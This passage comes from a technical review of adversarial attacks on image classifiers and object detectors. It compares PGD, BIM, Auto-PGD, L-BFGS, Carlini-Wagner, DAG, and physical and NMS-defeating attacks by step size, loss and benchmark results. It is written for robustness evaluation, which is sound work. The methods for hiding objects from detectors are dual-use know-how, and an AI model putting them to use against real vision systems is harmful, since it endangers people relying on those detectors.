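If a perturbation exceeds the budget, the projection $\Pi$ moves the image to the nearest point within the budget. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) lists projection as a difference between PGD and BIM, which clips. Under the L-infinity norm, the two operations are identical because clipping each value separately gives the nearest allowed point. They differ under the L2 norm, where projection shrinks the whole perturbation by a common factor. The L2 step also usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of the gradient's sign.

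Mądry and colleagues write the update with the gradient taken at the clean image $x$. An implementation should take it at the current iterate $x'_t$. If the gradient were always taken at $x$, every step would point in the same direction, and a run started from the clean image would end at the same point as FGSM.

Step 3 requires a way to compare restarts on each image. On a classifier, a restart succeeds if the label changes. A detector's mAP measures performance over a whole set of images, so the evaluator needs a per-image measure instead, such as the adversarial loss or the number of objects still correctly detected, and should report which one they used.

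### What papers mean by BIM and PGD

Some papers call BIM "iterative FGSM", or I-FGSM, and papers differ on how to distinguish BIM from PGD. Mądry and colleagues describe repeated FGSM as "essentially" PGD. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) credits PGD to Kurakin and colleagues and only the random start to Mądry's group. Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) allows PGD to start at either the clean image or a random point, which makes BIM a kind of PGD.

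DetecBench, the detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), benchmarks 61 object detectors. It runs both BIM and PGD, which differ only in PGD's random start. Its FGSM formula has a separate step size, followed by a clip to epsilon. If the step size is smaller than epsilon, FGSM uses only part of its budget and looks weaker than it is.

Other variations change the attack more seriously. The BIM formula in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) keeps pixels in the legal range but omits the clip to epsilon. Taken literally, it could let 20 steps of 0.01 change a value by 0.2, even if epsilon is smaller. *One Noise to Rule Them All* (2024) keeps the clip but uses epsilon itself as the step size. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), does the same in its formula for iterative FGSM with momentum, a variant that carries part of each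 step over to the next.

In the two-box example, BIM fails to converge when its step size is epsilon. The first step produces the same image as FGSM, with logits of −0.25 and 0.15. The second moves the first pixel back to zero and changes the logits to 0.05 and −0.05, so the first object reappears. The third returns to the FGSM image, and the attack alternates between the two images indefinitely. A reader comparing papers should therefore check the starting point, step size, number of steps, clip and number of restarts rather than rely on the attack's name.

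### Step size and number of steps

A useful first check is to multiply the step size by the number of steps and divide by epsilon. If the result is below 1, no pixel value can reach the edge of the budget from the clean image. At exactly 1, a value reaches the edge only if every step moves it in the same direction. The PGD that Cilloni and colleagues ran had this problem. At 2, a value can cross from one edge to the other.

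*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses 40 steps of size $2\epsilon/40$, so the step sizes add up to twice the budget $\epsilon$. The other settings below come from attacks on ImageNet photographs, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and the detectors in DetecBench.

| Source | Epsilon | Step size | Steps | Total distance ÷ epsilon |
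|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 8/255 | 1/255 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, training | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75 |
| *Attacking the Madry Defense Model* | any | 2ε/40 | 40 | 2 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, hardest test | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5 |
| DetecBench | 8/255 | 0.01 | 20 | 6.4 |

In DetecBench, a value that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the edge of its allowed range on the fourth step and can cross the whole range in seven. The remaining steps can be used for corrections, and the benchmark's results level off after about ten steps.

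Extra steps can matter more on a model that resists attack. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier was 87.3 percent accurate on clean images. FGSM lowered its accuracy to 56.1 percent, seven steps of PGD to 50.0 percent, and 20 steps of the same size to 45.8 percent.

But an attack with a long total distance can still fail if its steps are too coarse. To hide both boxes in the example, the second and third pixels must be at or very near the edge of the budget. With both at the edge, the first pixel must end between −0.025 and about −0.017. BIM reached that range because −0.02 is a multiple of its step. With a step of 0.05, the first pixel moves between 0 and −0.05 and never lands in the range, however long the attack runs.

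Any step below 0.008 would be too short to jump over the gap, but with a step of 0.005, the other two pixels need 20 steps to reach the edge. In general, a smaller fixed step can settle conflicts between boxes but explores the budget more slowly.

### When a random start should matter

The random change helps because the attack then measures its first gradient at a different point. The change does almost no damage by itself. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that noise with a mean of zero is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, and that its effects largely cancel across many pixels.

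DetecBench justifies the random start on the grounds that BIM needs many steps and may stay close to the clean image. This is not very convincing under the benchmark's own settings, where BIM can reach the edge of the budget in four steps. A stronger reason is that the gradient at the clean image may be misleading. In some adversarially trained models, the loss is flat or misleading at the clean image even though damaging perturbations exist nearby, a problem called gradient masking. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples*, researchers introduced RAND-FGSM, a version of FGSM with a random component, to get around this problem.

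PGD can also reach different local maxima from different starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The perturbations they compared were about as far apart as random points within the budget, but the final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. This held for ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers and is good evidence that one run usually does nearly as well as many.

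Even so, restarts did find some additional failures. On an adversarially trained MNIST classifier with a clean accuracy of 98.8 percent, Mądry and colleagues got these results at an epsilon of 0.3:

| Steps per run | Runs | Passes per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Going from one run of 40 steps to 20 runs took 20 times as much computation and lowered accuracy by another 2.8 points. A few images were probably so close to being misclassified that a slightly higher loss was enough to change the prediction. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) also reports that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially on models trained for robustness.

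A single random start replaces BIM's starting point with another, which may be better or worse for a given image. In the two-box example with a step of 0.02, a random start shifts all the values that the first pixel can reach. BIM happens to succeed here, but only about four in ten randomly started runs would land in the gap. Five random starts raise the chance that at least one run hides both objects to above nine in ten.

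A random start can also weaken the attack when the steps are few and small. With Kurakin's ten steps of 1 and an epsilon of 8, a perturbation that starts at −8 reaches only +2, even if every step goes up. BIM starts from zero and would reach +8.

BIM and PGD should therefore perform about equally well on an ordinary detector when each makes a single run with enough steps to cross the allowed perturbation range. They should also perform similarly when epsilon is very small. Mądry and colleagues found that at small budgets the loss was often linear enough for even FGSM to come close to PGD. BIM and PGD will also appear equal whenever both drive mAP to about zero, regardless of any effect from the starting point. A gap is more likely on an adversarially trained detector, mainly when PGD has several restarts. If a study reports a large gap between single runs on an undefended detector, a difference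 in step size or number of steps is the first thing to look for.

Random starts are also useful in adversarial training, where the model sees each image many times. A new start each time gives the model more varied attacks to learn from. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* calls this difference from plain FGSM training critically important.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein removed the choice of step size. They criticized PGD with a fixed step for three reasons. A fixed step does not guarantee convergence, even on simple convex problems. The procedure ignores how many steps remain, and the loss usually stops rising after the first few, so a high step count is weak evidence of an attack's strength. The procedure also doesn't adjust when progress stalls.

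Their version, Auto-PGD or APGD, begins with a very large step and shortens it when the loss stops improving:

1. Set the step size $\eta$ to $2\epsilon$, enough to move any value from one edge of the budget to the other.
2. Take an ordinary PGD step from the current image $x'_k$ and call the result $u$. Then add some momentum from the previous move:

$$x'_{k+1} = \Pi\left[x'_k + 0.75\,(u - x'_k) + 0.25\,(x'_k - x'_{k-1})\right]$$

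3. Keep a record of the image with the highest loss so far.
4. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it too if the last checkpoint left the step size alone and the best loss has not improved since.
5. After each halving, continue from the best image on record.

The first step has no momentum, so a run from the clean image reaches the FGSM result after one step. With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. They get closer together because the attack explores first and refines later. If the attack halves the step size at every checkpoint, the final size is $\epsilon/128$. The two-box example needs a shrinking step size like this, since large steps get the second and third pixels to the edge and small steps let the first pixel settle in the gap.

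Auto-PGD needs one pass per step, the same as PGD, and the user chooses only the number of steps. It can be applied to detectors as well as classifiers because it needs only a gradient and a single loss value to track, and any of the detector losses discussed earlier provides both.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 classifiers trained to resist L-infinity attacks. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, on which a constant step of $2\epsilon$ worked best. The next table gives the average share of images still classified correctly after each attack. The fixed-step column shows PGD with momentum and a step of $\epsilon/4$, the version of PGD that most often did best.

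| Loss | PGD, fixed step | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini-Wagner margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Croce and Hein's own loss | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Adapting the step size lowered survival by 1 to 2 points, while replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered it by more than 4. The choice of loss therefore mattered more than the step rule on these classifiers, provided the fixed step size was reasonable.

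There is much less evidence from detectors. Kang and Baek's test of APGD on EMS-YOLO does not cleanly separate the effect of the adaptive step from the effect of running more steps. An evaluator would have to run APGD and PGD with the same loss and number of steps, and try several fixed step sizes for PGD, to isolate the benefit of an adaptive step on a detector.

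## Attacks that seek the smallest perturbation: L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner

Given a definition of failure, L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest perturbation that causes it, whereas FGSM, BIM and PGD work within a perturbation budget set in advance. The size of the perturbation found for each image measures how close the detector was to failing on that image.

Which perturbation is smallest depends on the norm, as the earlier example with two boxes and three pixels shows. In that example, the attacker hides both objects by bringing both logits to zero or below. The table gives the smallest perturbation that does this under each norm, followed by the one BIM found.

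| Perturbation | Changes to the three pixels | Pixels changed (L0) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L0 | 0, 0.200, 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Smallest L2 | −0.020, 0.112, −0.056 | 3 | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| Smallest L-infinity | −0.020, 0.093, −0.093 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.093 |
| BIM, budget 0.1 | −0.020, 0.100, −0.100 | 3 | 0.143 | 0.100 |

The smallest L2 perturbation raises the second pixel by 0.112, which exceeds BIM's L-infinity budget of 0.1. BIM's perturbation stays within that budget but has a larger L2 norm, so which of the two is smaller depends on the norm.

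### The L-BFGS attack

An optimiser cannot easily handle the condition that the network must give a particular wrong answer, since the answer changes abruptly. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. In the form that later papers use, the attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + L(x+\delta,\ y^{*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss for the wrong answer $y^{*}$ and $c$ sets the price of a large perturbation. The attack runs as follows:

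1. Choose a wrong answer and a value of $c$.
2. Starting from the clean image, minimise the sum with L-BFGS. This optimiser uses its last few gradients to estimate how the loss curves, and a box-constrained version keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.
3. Run the network on the result. If it gives the wrong answer, raise $c$ to demand a smaller perturbation. If not, lower $c$.
4. Repeat, and keep the smallest perturbation that worked.

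(Szegedy and colleagues describe the search as one for the minimum $c$ that succeeds. With $c$ multiplying the size of the perturbation, an implementation should look for the largest.)

The procedure would be exact if the loss were convex. On neural networks it is approximate, but it worked on every image Szegedy and colleagues tried. For 64 photographs and the classifier AlexNet, the average root mean square change was 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of two small networks to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51 percent.

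Goodfellow and colleagues wrote early on that L-BFGS optimisation required so much computation that generating such examples continually during training was impractical. The loss is also poorly suited to finding the smallest perturbation, as the two-box example shows. Suppose the attack penalises each box with the cross-entropy for "no object", $\log(1+e^{z})$. The best choice of $c$ then gives changes of about (−0.065, 0.184, −0.092), with an L2 length of 0.215, which is 70 percent longer than necessary.

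The excess comes from the first box. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the attack keeps lowering that box's logit, to about −0.22, after it has hidden the object. It does this partly by lowering the first pixel, which raises the second box's logit, so the other two pixels have to change more to compensate.

### A loss that stops at the boundary

Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses and settled on one that compares logits directly:

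$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\right)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants. When $\kappa = 0$, the loss is the amount by which the largest other logit exceeds the target's. If the target's logit is 3 and the largest other logit is 5, the loss is 2. The loss falls to zero once the target's logit matches the largest other logit, and then only the size of the perturbation is left to minimize.

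On handwritten digits with randomly chosen targets, this loss and cross-entropy both always succeeded, with average L2 distortions of 3.47 and 4.35 respectively. Three of the other losses, which used probabilities where the margin uses logits, succeeded only 44 to 55 percent of the time.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the weakness of cross-entropy to the changing size of its gradient, which they measured at about $2^{-20}$ near a clean image and $2^{-1}$ near the closest adversarial one. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end, and the optimiser lowers the loss quickly while giving distance little weight.

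Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a classifier in a way that makes its logits very large, took this to an extreme. In Carlini and Wagner's test, the logits' average total magnitude rose from 5.8 to 482. The cross-entropy gradient became so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded it to zero, and L-BFGS could not make progress. L-BFGS succeeded when they used the margin loss instead.

A detector's objectness score can saturate in the same way. If a box has an objectness logit of 10, the gradient of the training loss $-\log \hat{C}$ with respect to that logit has a magnitude of about 0.00005, while a loss on the logit itself has a gradient of 1. FGSM and PGD discard the gradient's overall scale when they take its sign, but that scale affects attacks that balance the loss against the size of the perturbation, so a loss on the logit is the safer choice for them.

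### The Carlini-Wagner algorithm

The basic version minimises the L2 norm. It moves the constant to the other term, so that here $c$ multiplies the loss:

$$\min_{w}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,f(x'), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w)+1\right)$$

The new variable $w$ can be any number, but $\tanh(w)$ lies between −1 and 1, which keeps the pixel value between 0 and 1. A $w$ of 0 gives a mid-grey 0.5, and a $w$ of 2 gives 0.98. The optimiser therefore never needs to clip a pixel. Clipping can disrupt methods that carry momentum from one step to the next. Pure black and pure white would need an infinite $w$, so Carlini and Wagner adjust the scaling slightly. The substitution matters less than the loss. With the same loss, projecting back into the legal range instead gave an average distortion of 3.41, practically equal to the 3.47 above.

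1. Choose a small $c$ and set $w$ to match the clean image.
2. Minimise the sum over $w$ with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable.
3. Record the smallest successful perturbation seen so far.
4. If the attack succeeded, lower $c$. If it failed, raise it. Repeat as a binary search.
5. Optionally, start again from random points near the clean image, no further away than the best perturbation found so far.

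To compare loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ and ran 10,000 Adam steps for each. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found perturbations of the same quality, but more slowly than Adam.

In the two-box example, let $f$ be the sum of the positive logits. At $c = 0.1$, the minimum hides the first object but leaves the second with a logit of 0.04, so the search has to raise $c$. Above about 0.126, the minimum is the smallest L2 perturbation in the table, and raising $c$ further does not change it. On a real network, too large a $c$ makes the perturbation larger than necessary. In Carlini and Wagner's digit tests, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and always succeeded with $c$ above 1 but gave larger perturbations. In 70 percent of cases, the smallest successful $c$ gave a result within 5 percent of the one from the best $c$.

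The parameter $\kappa$ sets how far past the boundary the attack must go. At zero, the result lies on the boundary, and saving the image can undo the attack because image files round each value to one of 256 levels. Rounding moves a value by up to 0.002, which could raise the logits in the example by up to 0.009. A $\kappa$ of 0.01 would guard against that but lengthen the perturbation from 0.127 to 0.136. Carlini and Wagner kept $\kappa$ at zero and repaired any damage from rounding by adjusting one pixel at a time, but they used larger values to make images that also fooled a second network.

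#### The L0 and L-infinity versions

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the L0 version eliminates pixels one at a time. It runs the L2 attack, estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by the gradient there, and freezes the pixel that contributed least at its original value. It repeats this on the remaining pixels until the L2 attack no longer succeeds, starting each run from the previous solution to save time. The final set of changed pixels is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible.

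The L-infinity norm has a gradient only at the pixel with the largest change. If two pixels have changed by nearly equal amounts, the optimiser reduces one, lets the other grow, and then swaps them, without getting anywhere. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\ 0)$$

The threshold starts at 1. Whenever all changes fit below it, the attack multiplies it by 0.9 and continues. (The printed formula lacks the absolute value, without which large negative changes would go unpunished.)

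### How the attacks rank on classifiers

Carlini and Wagner compared their L-infinity attack with FGSM and BIM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They searched for the smallest epsilon at which each of the older attacks worked. The table gives the average perturbation on the 0 to 1 scale, with the success rate in brackets.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Average target | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
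| Carlini-Wagner | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |
| BIM | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| FGSM | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |

All three did equally well when any wrong label counted as success, which is the condition closest to an untargeted attack on a detector. Carlini-Wagner did better on specific targets. Part of its lead over BIM may come from BIM's step size, which Carlini and Wagner fixed at 1/256. This is about two thirds of a perturbation budget of 0.006, too coarse for fine corrections. On CIFAR-10, BIM needed a slightly smaller perturbation than Carlini-Wagner for the easiest target, about 0.008 against 0.009, although the paper claims that Carlini-Wagner finds closer adversarial examples on all its datasets.

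In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) compared the L-BFGS, BIM and Carlini-Wagner attacks using only the direction in which each one moves the image, which they followed in simple repeated steps. They left out the L-BFGS optimiser and the search over $c$, so the results rank losses rather than complete attacks. They counted the steps needed to reach a target label on ImageNet photographs, for 1,000 adversarial examples per method.

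| Direction of each step | Attack it comes from | Steps, same multiplier | Steps, same amount of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy gradient | L-BFGS | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of that gradient | BIM | 80 | 116 |
| Logits of target and strongest rival | Carlini-Wagner | 126 | 95 |

With the same multiplier, BIM's direction was the fastest, but only because taking the sign makes each step much larger. When Ozbulak and colleagues scaled every step to the same sum of absolute changes, BIM's direction became the slowest, and they conclude that BIM is the worst of the three at equal perturbation. This conclusion depends on the measure, because a sign step changes every pixel and so reaches a given sum quickly. A sign step also makes the most efficient use of an L-infinity limit, and they did find much smaller L-infinity changes with it.

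Cross-entropy also reached the target with the least L2 change in their tests, the reverse of what Carlini and Wagner found. Rescaling each step probably explains the difference, because it corrects for tiny gradients near the clean image. Each step took nearly the same time with all the losses, so Carlini-Wagner is slow because of its long search.

The best evidence for ranking complete attacks comes from *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024). It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on classifiers, most of which were trained or built to resist attack, and allowed each attack a total of 2,000 forward and backward runs per image. To compare fixed-budget attacks with attacks that seek the smallest perturbation, *AttackBench* searched for the smallest epsilon at which each fixed-budget attack worked. The search doubles or halves epsilon until it has one value that works and one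 that fails, then narrows the range between them.

Their score, called optimality, compares an attack's perturbations with the smallest that any attack found for the same image. An attack that always found the smallest would score 100 percent. These are results for the L-infinity norm on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Optimality | Images fooled at any size |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 97.5% | 100% |
| BIM | 94.6% | 99.9% |
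| FGSM | 62.9% | 97.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 62.5% | 86.2% |

PGD ranked just behind BIM. The Carlini-Wagner attack, designed to find small perturbations, did no better than a single-step attack with a search over epsilon. It failed altogether on about one image in seven. Under the L2 norm, Carlini-Wagner ranked outside both the top five and the bottom five attacks on CIFAR-10.

The limit on computation hurt Carlini-Wagner more than the other attacks. Cinà and colleagues had to fit its steps and its search over $c$ into 2,000 runs, while most implementations take 10,000 steps for each value of $c$ by default. The test therefore doesn't show how the attack would rank with unlimited time. Scores also varied widely between implementations of the same attack. On ImageNet under the L-infinity norm, one version of Auto-PGD scored 97 percent and another, with a different default loss, scored 39.1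 percent. L-BFGS was not among the 20 attacks tested.

Someone testing a detector can use BIM or Auto-PGD, combined with a search over epsilon, in place of a smallest-perturbation attack. Both are easier to adapt to detectors, and the tester can reuse runs already done at fixed budgets.

### Deciding when a detector has failed

Every smallest-perturbation attack has to check after each trial whether it succeeded. The label is enough to decide this for a classifier, but for a detector the tester has to define success, and that definition largely determines the reported perturbation size.

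In the two-box example, hiding only the first object takes an L2 perturbation of 0.062, and hiding only the second takes 0.044. Hiding both takes 0.127, more than their sum, because hiding each box requires changing the first pixel in the opposite direction. An average perturbation size for a detector therefore means little unless the paper defines a successful attack.

A rule that counts any detection error as a success is too weak, because detectors often miss an object or report a false one in a clean image, and such an image would count as a success with no perturbation. Requiring every object to disappear avoids this, but a single box that is hard to remove can then decide the result for the whole image. A compromise is to require the attack to remove a fixed share of the objects that the detector found correctly in the clean image.

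The tester should apply the rule to the final output, after the confidence threshold and NMS. The loss has to act earlier, on the scores of the candidate boxes, since discarded boxes no longer appear in the output. One version that hides objects is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \sum_{k} \max(z_k - z_{\min},\ -\kappa)$$

where $k$ runs over the candidates near real objects, $z_k$ is a candidate's logit and $z_{\min}$ is the logit at the confidence threshold. Boxes already below the threshold by $\kappa$ drop out of the gradient.

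L-BFGS could optimize the same objective, but Choi and Tian, Cilloni and colleagues, and Lébé and colleagues all left it out of their detector experiments. A likely difficulty is that the gradient jumps whenever a box enters or leaves the sum. L-BFGS estimates curvature by comparing successive gradients, so these jumps make the estimate unreliable. Memory is not an obstacle, since a few past gradients of an image take little space to store.

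### DAG: a margin for every proposal

The first large test of a margin loss on detectors came from Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation or DAG, treats an image as a collection of small classification problems. In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, each region proposal is one of them. The attack gives every proposal $n$ a wrong label $l'_n$ in place of its correct label $l_n$, and lowers the sum

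$$L = \sum_{n} \left[ Z_{l_n}(x', n) - Z_{l'_n}(x', n) \right]$$

Each term is the margin of the right class over the chosen wrong one. Carlini and Wagner compare the target with whichever rival is currently strongest, while DAG keeps the same pair of classes throughout. The procedure is:

1. Draw a random reassignment of the classes for the image, so that, for instance, every dog becomes a train.
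2. Run the detector's classifier on all the chosen proposals and find those that still have their correct label.
3. Add up the gradients of the margins for those proposals only.
4. Scale the result so that its largest value is 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, and move the image by that amount to lower the margins.
5. Stop when no proposal has its correct label, or after 150 steps.

Like the zero floor in the Carlini-Wagner loss, the second step stops proposals from influencing the pixel changes once the attack has succeeded on them. A proposal drops out as soon as its label is wrong, even if that label is not the one the attacker chose.

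Perturbing an image leads Faster R-CNN's region proposal network to suggest new regions, which the detector may classify correctly even if the attack has fooled all the old ones. Xie and colleagues dealt with this by attacking far more regions. They raised the overlap limit in the proposal network's NMS from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. They attacked the proposals that had an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and a score above 0.1 for its class. Any new region was then likely to lie within a few pixels of one the attack had already fooled, and mAP fell further as the proposals became denser. YOLO and SSD predict from fixed grid cells or anchors, so an attack on them can cover every candidate from the start.

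The table below shows mAP in percent on 4,952 Pascal VOC test images. For the last column, Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows or columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image.

| Faster R-CNN model | Clean | DAG | Shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, VOC 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| ZFNet, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
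| VGG-16, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

Shuffling the perturbation moves each change without altering its size, yet it removed nearly all the damage. The damage therefore depended on the pattern of the changes, since their size alone had almost no effect.

DAG falls between the two families of attacks. It has no epsilon and keeps perturbations small by stopping early, but its loss doesn't penalise size and it never searches for a smaller solution. On the two models trained on VOC 2007 alone, it needed 47 and 41 steps on average. Its perturbations on the four detectors measured between 0.0015 and 0.0027, as the root mean square over pixels of each pixel's three-colour change. On the same measure, a perturbation that altered every value by 0.031, the budget that Chow and colleagues used for TOG, would be 0.054. DAG's perturbations were therefore at least 20 times smaller, while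 mAP after the attack was not far above that for TOG. Lébé and colleagues later compared DAG with other attacks at equal L2 budgets, which removes this advantage.

The stopping rule matters in any reimplementation. In segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports that DAG's released code stops once it has fooled the network on 99 percent of the pixels. The published algorithm requires 100 percent, which rarely happens on a large set of street scenes even after hundreds of steps. A tester who follows the publication would run many more steps for the last 1 percent and report larger perturbations for nominally the same attack.

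### Printed signs and crowded boxes

The same framework can accommodate goals other than a small digital change. *ShapeShifter* (2018) set out to make Faster R-CNN misread a real object in front of a camera, where distance, angle and lighting vary from one photograph to the next. It adapts expectation over transformation, a technique from attacks on image classifiers that averages the loss over random changes to the image. With a penalty on the size of the perturbation, the objective is

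$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ L\left(\tau(x+\delta),\ y^{*}\right) \right]$$

At each step, the attacker draws several transformations $\tau$, such as a rotation, a change of scale or a new background, and averages their gradients. A perturbation that works from only one viewpoint lowers the average loss very little, so the optimiser moves towards patterns that work from many. On Faster R-CNN, the loss can act on the class scores of each region proposal, much as in DAG.

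Success against a physical object is measured as a rate, such as the share of photographs in which the detector reports the wrong class. The constant $c$ then sets a compromise between a pattern that people overlook and one that works reliably, instead of leading to a single smallest perturbation. An attacker who wants reliability may accept a clearly visible pattern, so perturbation sizes from physical attacks are not directly comparable with those from digital ones.

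Daedalus, an attack from 2019, uses the optimisation to defeat NMS by shrinking the predicted boxes until they hardly overlap, so that NMS no longer removes them as duplicates. For example, two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels on the same object, with centres 20 pixels apart, have an IoU of 0.67, so NMS with a limit of 0.5 removes one of them. If the attack shrinks both to 15 by 15 pixels without moving their centres, they no longer touch, and NMS keeps both. When this happens to thousands of candidates, the detector fills the image with tiny false detections. The loss has to act on scores as well as box sizes, because a shrunken box still needs enough confidence to pass the threshold.

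### When "C&W" means only the loss

Many papers that list a "C&W" attack do not run the algorithm described above. They take the margin loss and put it inside BIM or PGD:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi\left[x'_t - \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla f(x'_t)\right]$$

This version has no penalty on size, no search over $c$ and no tanh variable. It is a fixed-budget attack that uses as much perturbation as epsilon allows. Croce and Hein used the loss this way in their comparison of step rules on classifiers, and Kang and Baek did so on a pulse-based detector. Both accurately describe it as a change of loss, but a table that lists "C&W" beside "PGD" without explanation can make them look like two different algorithms.

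The shortcut makes sense for three reasons. The full attack returns a different perturbation size for each image, which does not fit a table where every row has the same epsilon. Its L2 version may also exceed an L-infinity budget, as it did in the two-box example. Finally, Croce and Hein's tests with PGD showed that the margin loss is useful on its own.

The BIM run in the two-box example was such a hybrid. Its loss was the sum of the positive logits, which is a margin loss with $\kappa = 0$. Many papers would label that run "C&W". It hid both objects with an L2 perturbation of 0.143, while the full algorithm would have found one of 0.127.

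A reader can usually identify the version from the settings. An epsilon and a step size indicate the hybrid, while a confidence value, a number of binary-search steps and an average distortion indicate the full algorithm. If "C&W" and PGD share the same epsilon, step size and number of steps, any gap between their results measures the effect of the loss function, not whether searching for the smallest perturbation works better than staying within a fixed budget.

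## Matching perturbation size and computing cost

Two attacks can be compared fairly only if both are allowed to change the image by the same amount and use a similar amount of computation. Cinà and colleagues point out that papers on new attacks rarely hold the number of forward and backward passes constant, which favours attacks that need more of them. Perturbation sizes can mostly be matched by converting units, but matching computation requires counting the passes each attack actually runs.

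### Pixel scales

Converting from the 0 to 1 pixel scale to the 0 to 255 scale multiplies the L-infinity and L2 norms by 255 and leaves L0 unchanged. It multiplies the squared L2 distance in the Carlini-Wagner objective by 255², or 65,025, so a tester has to multiply the constant $c$ by the same factor.

Many networks standardise their input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, often about 0.225 on the 0 to 1 scale. If the attack code applies an epsilon of 0.031 after that step, the budget on the original scale is only 0.007, or 1.8 out of 255, and the detector will look more robust than it is.

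Some papers give size as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it depends only on the root mean square (RMS) change per value:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -20\,\log_{10}(\mathrm{RMS})$$

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means a smaller change to the image, and changing every value by 8/255 gives a PSNR of 30.1 decibels. In their Pascal VOC test, Cilloni and colleagues list 21 decibels for FGSM and 28 for PGD, which convert to RMS changes of 0.089 and 0.040. PGD's perturbations were less than half the size of FGSM's. This is consistent with their PGD implementation, which took short steps and seldom used the whole perturbation budget.

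### L2 budgets and image size

For an image with $n$ pixel values, the two main norms limit each other:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The left inequality becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the right one when all values change by the same amount. The same L-infinity budget therefore allows a perturbation with a larger L2 norm on a larger image. The last column of the table shows how much each value changes when an L2 budget of 0.5, a common choice for CIFAR-10 classifiers, is spread evenly over the image.

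| Colour image | Pixel values | Largest L2 length at 8/255 | Even change from an L2 budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 1.7 | 2.3/255 |
| 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.33/255 |
| 640 by 640 | 1,228,800 | 34.8 | 0.12/255 |

An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a 640 by 640 detector input changes each value by about an eighth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, so saving the image would erase the perturbation. The attacker could instead change about 16,000 values by one full step each, but that is only 1.3 percent of the image's values. The same L2 budget is therefore a much easier test for a detector with this input size than for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

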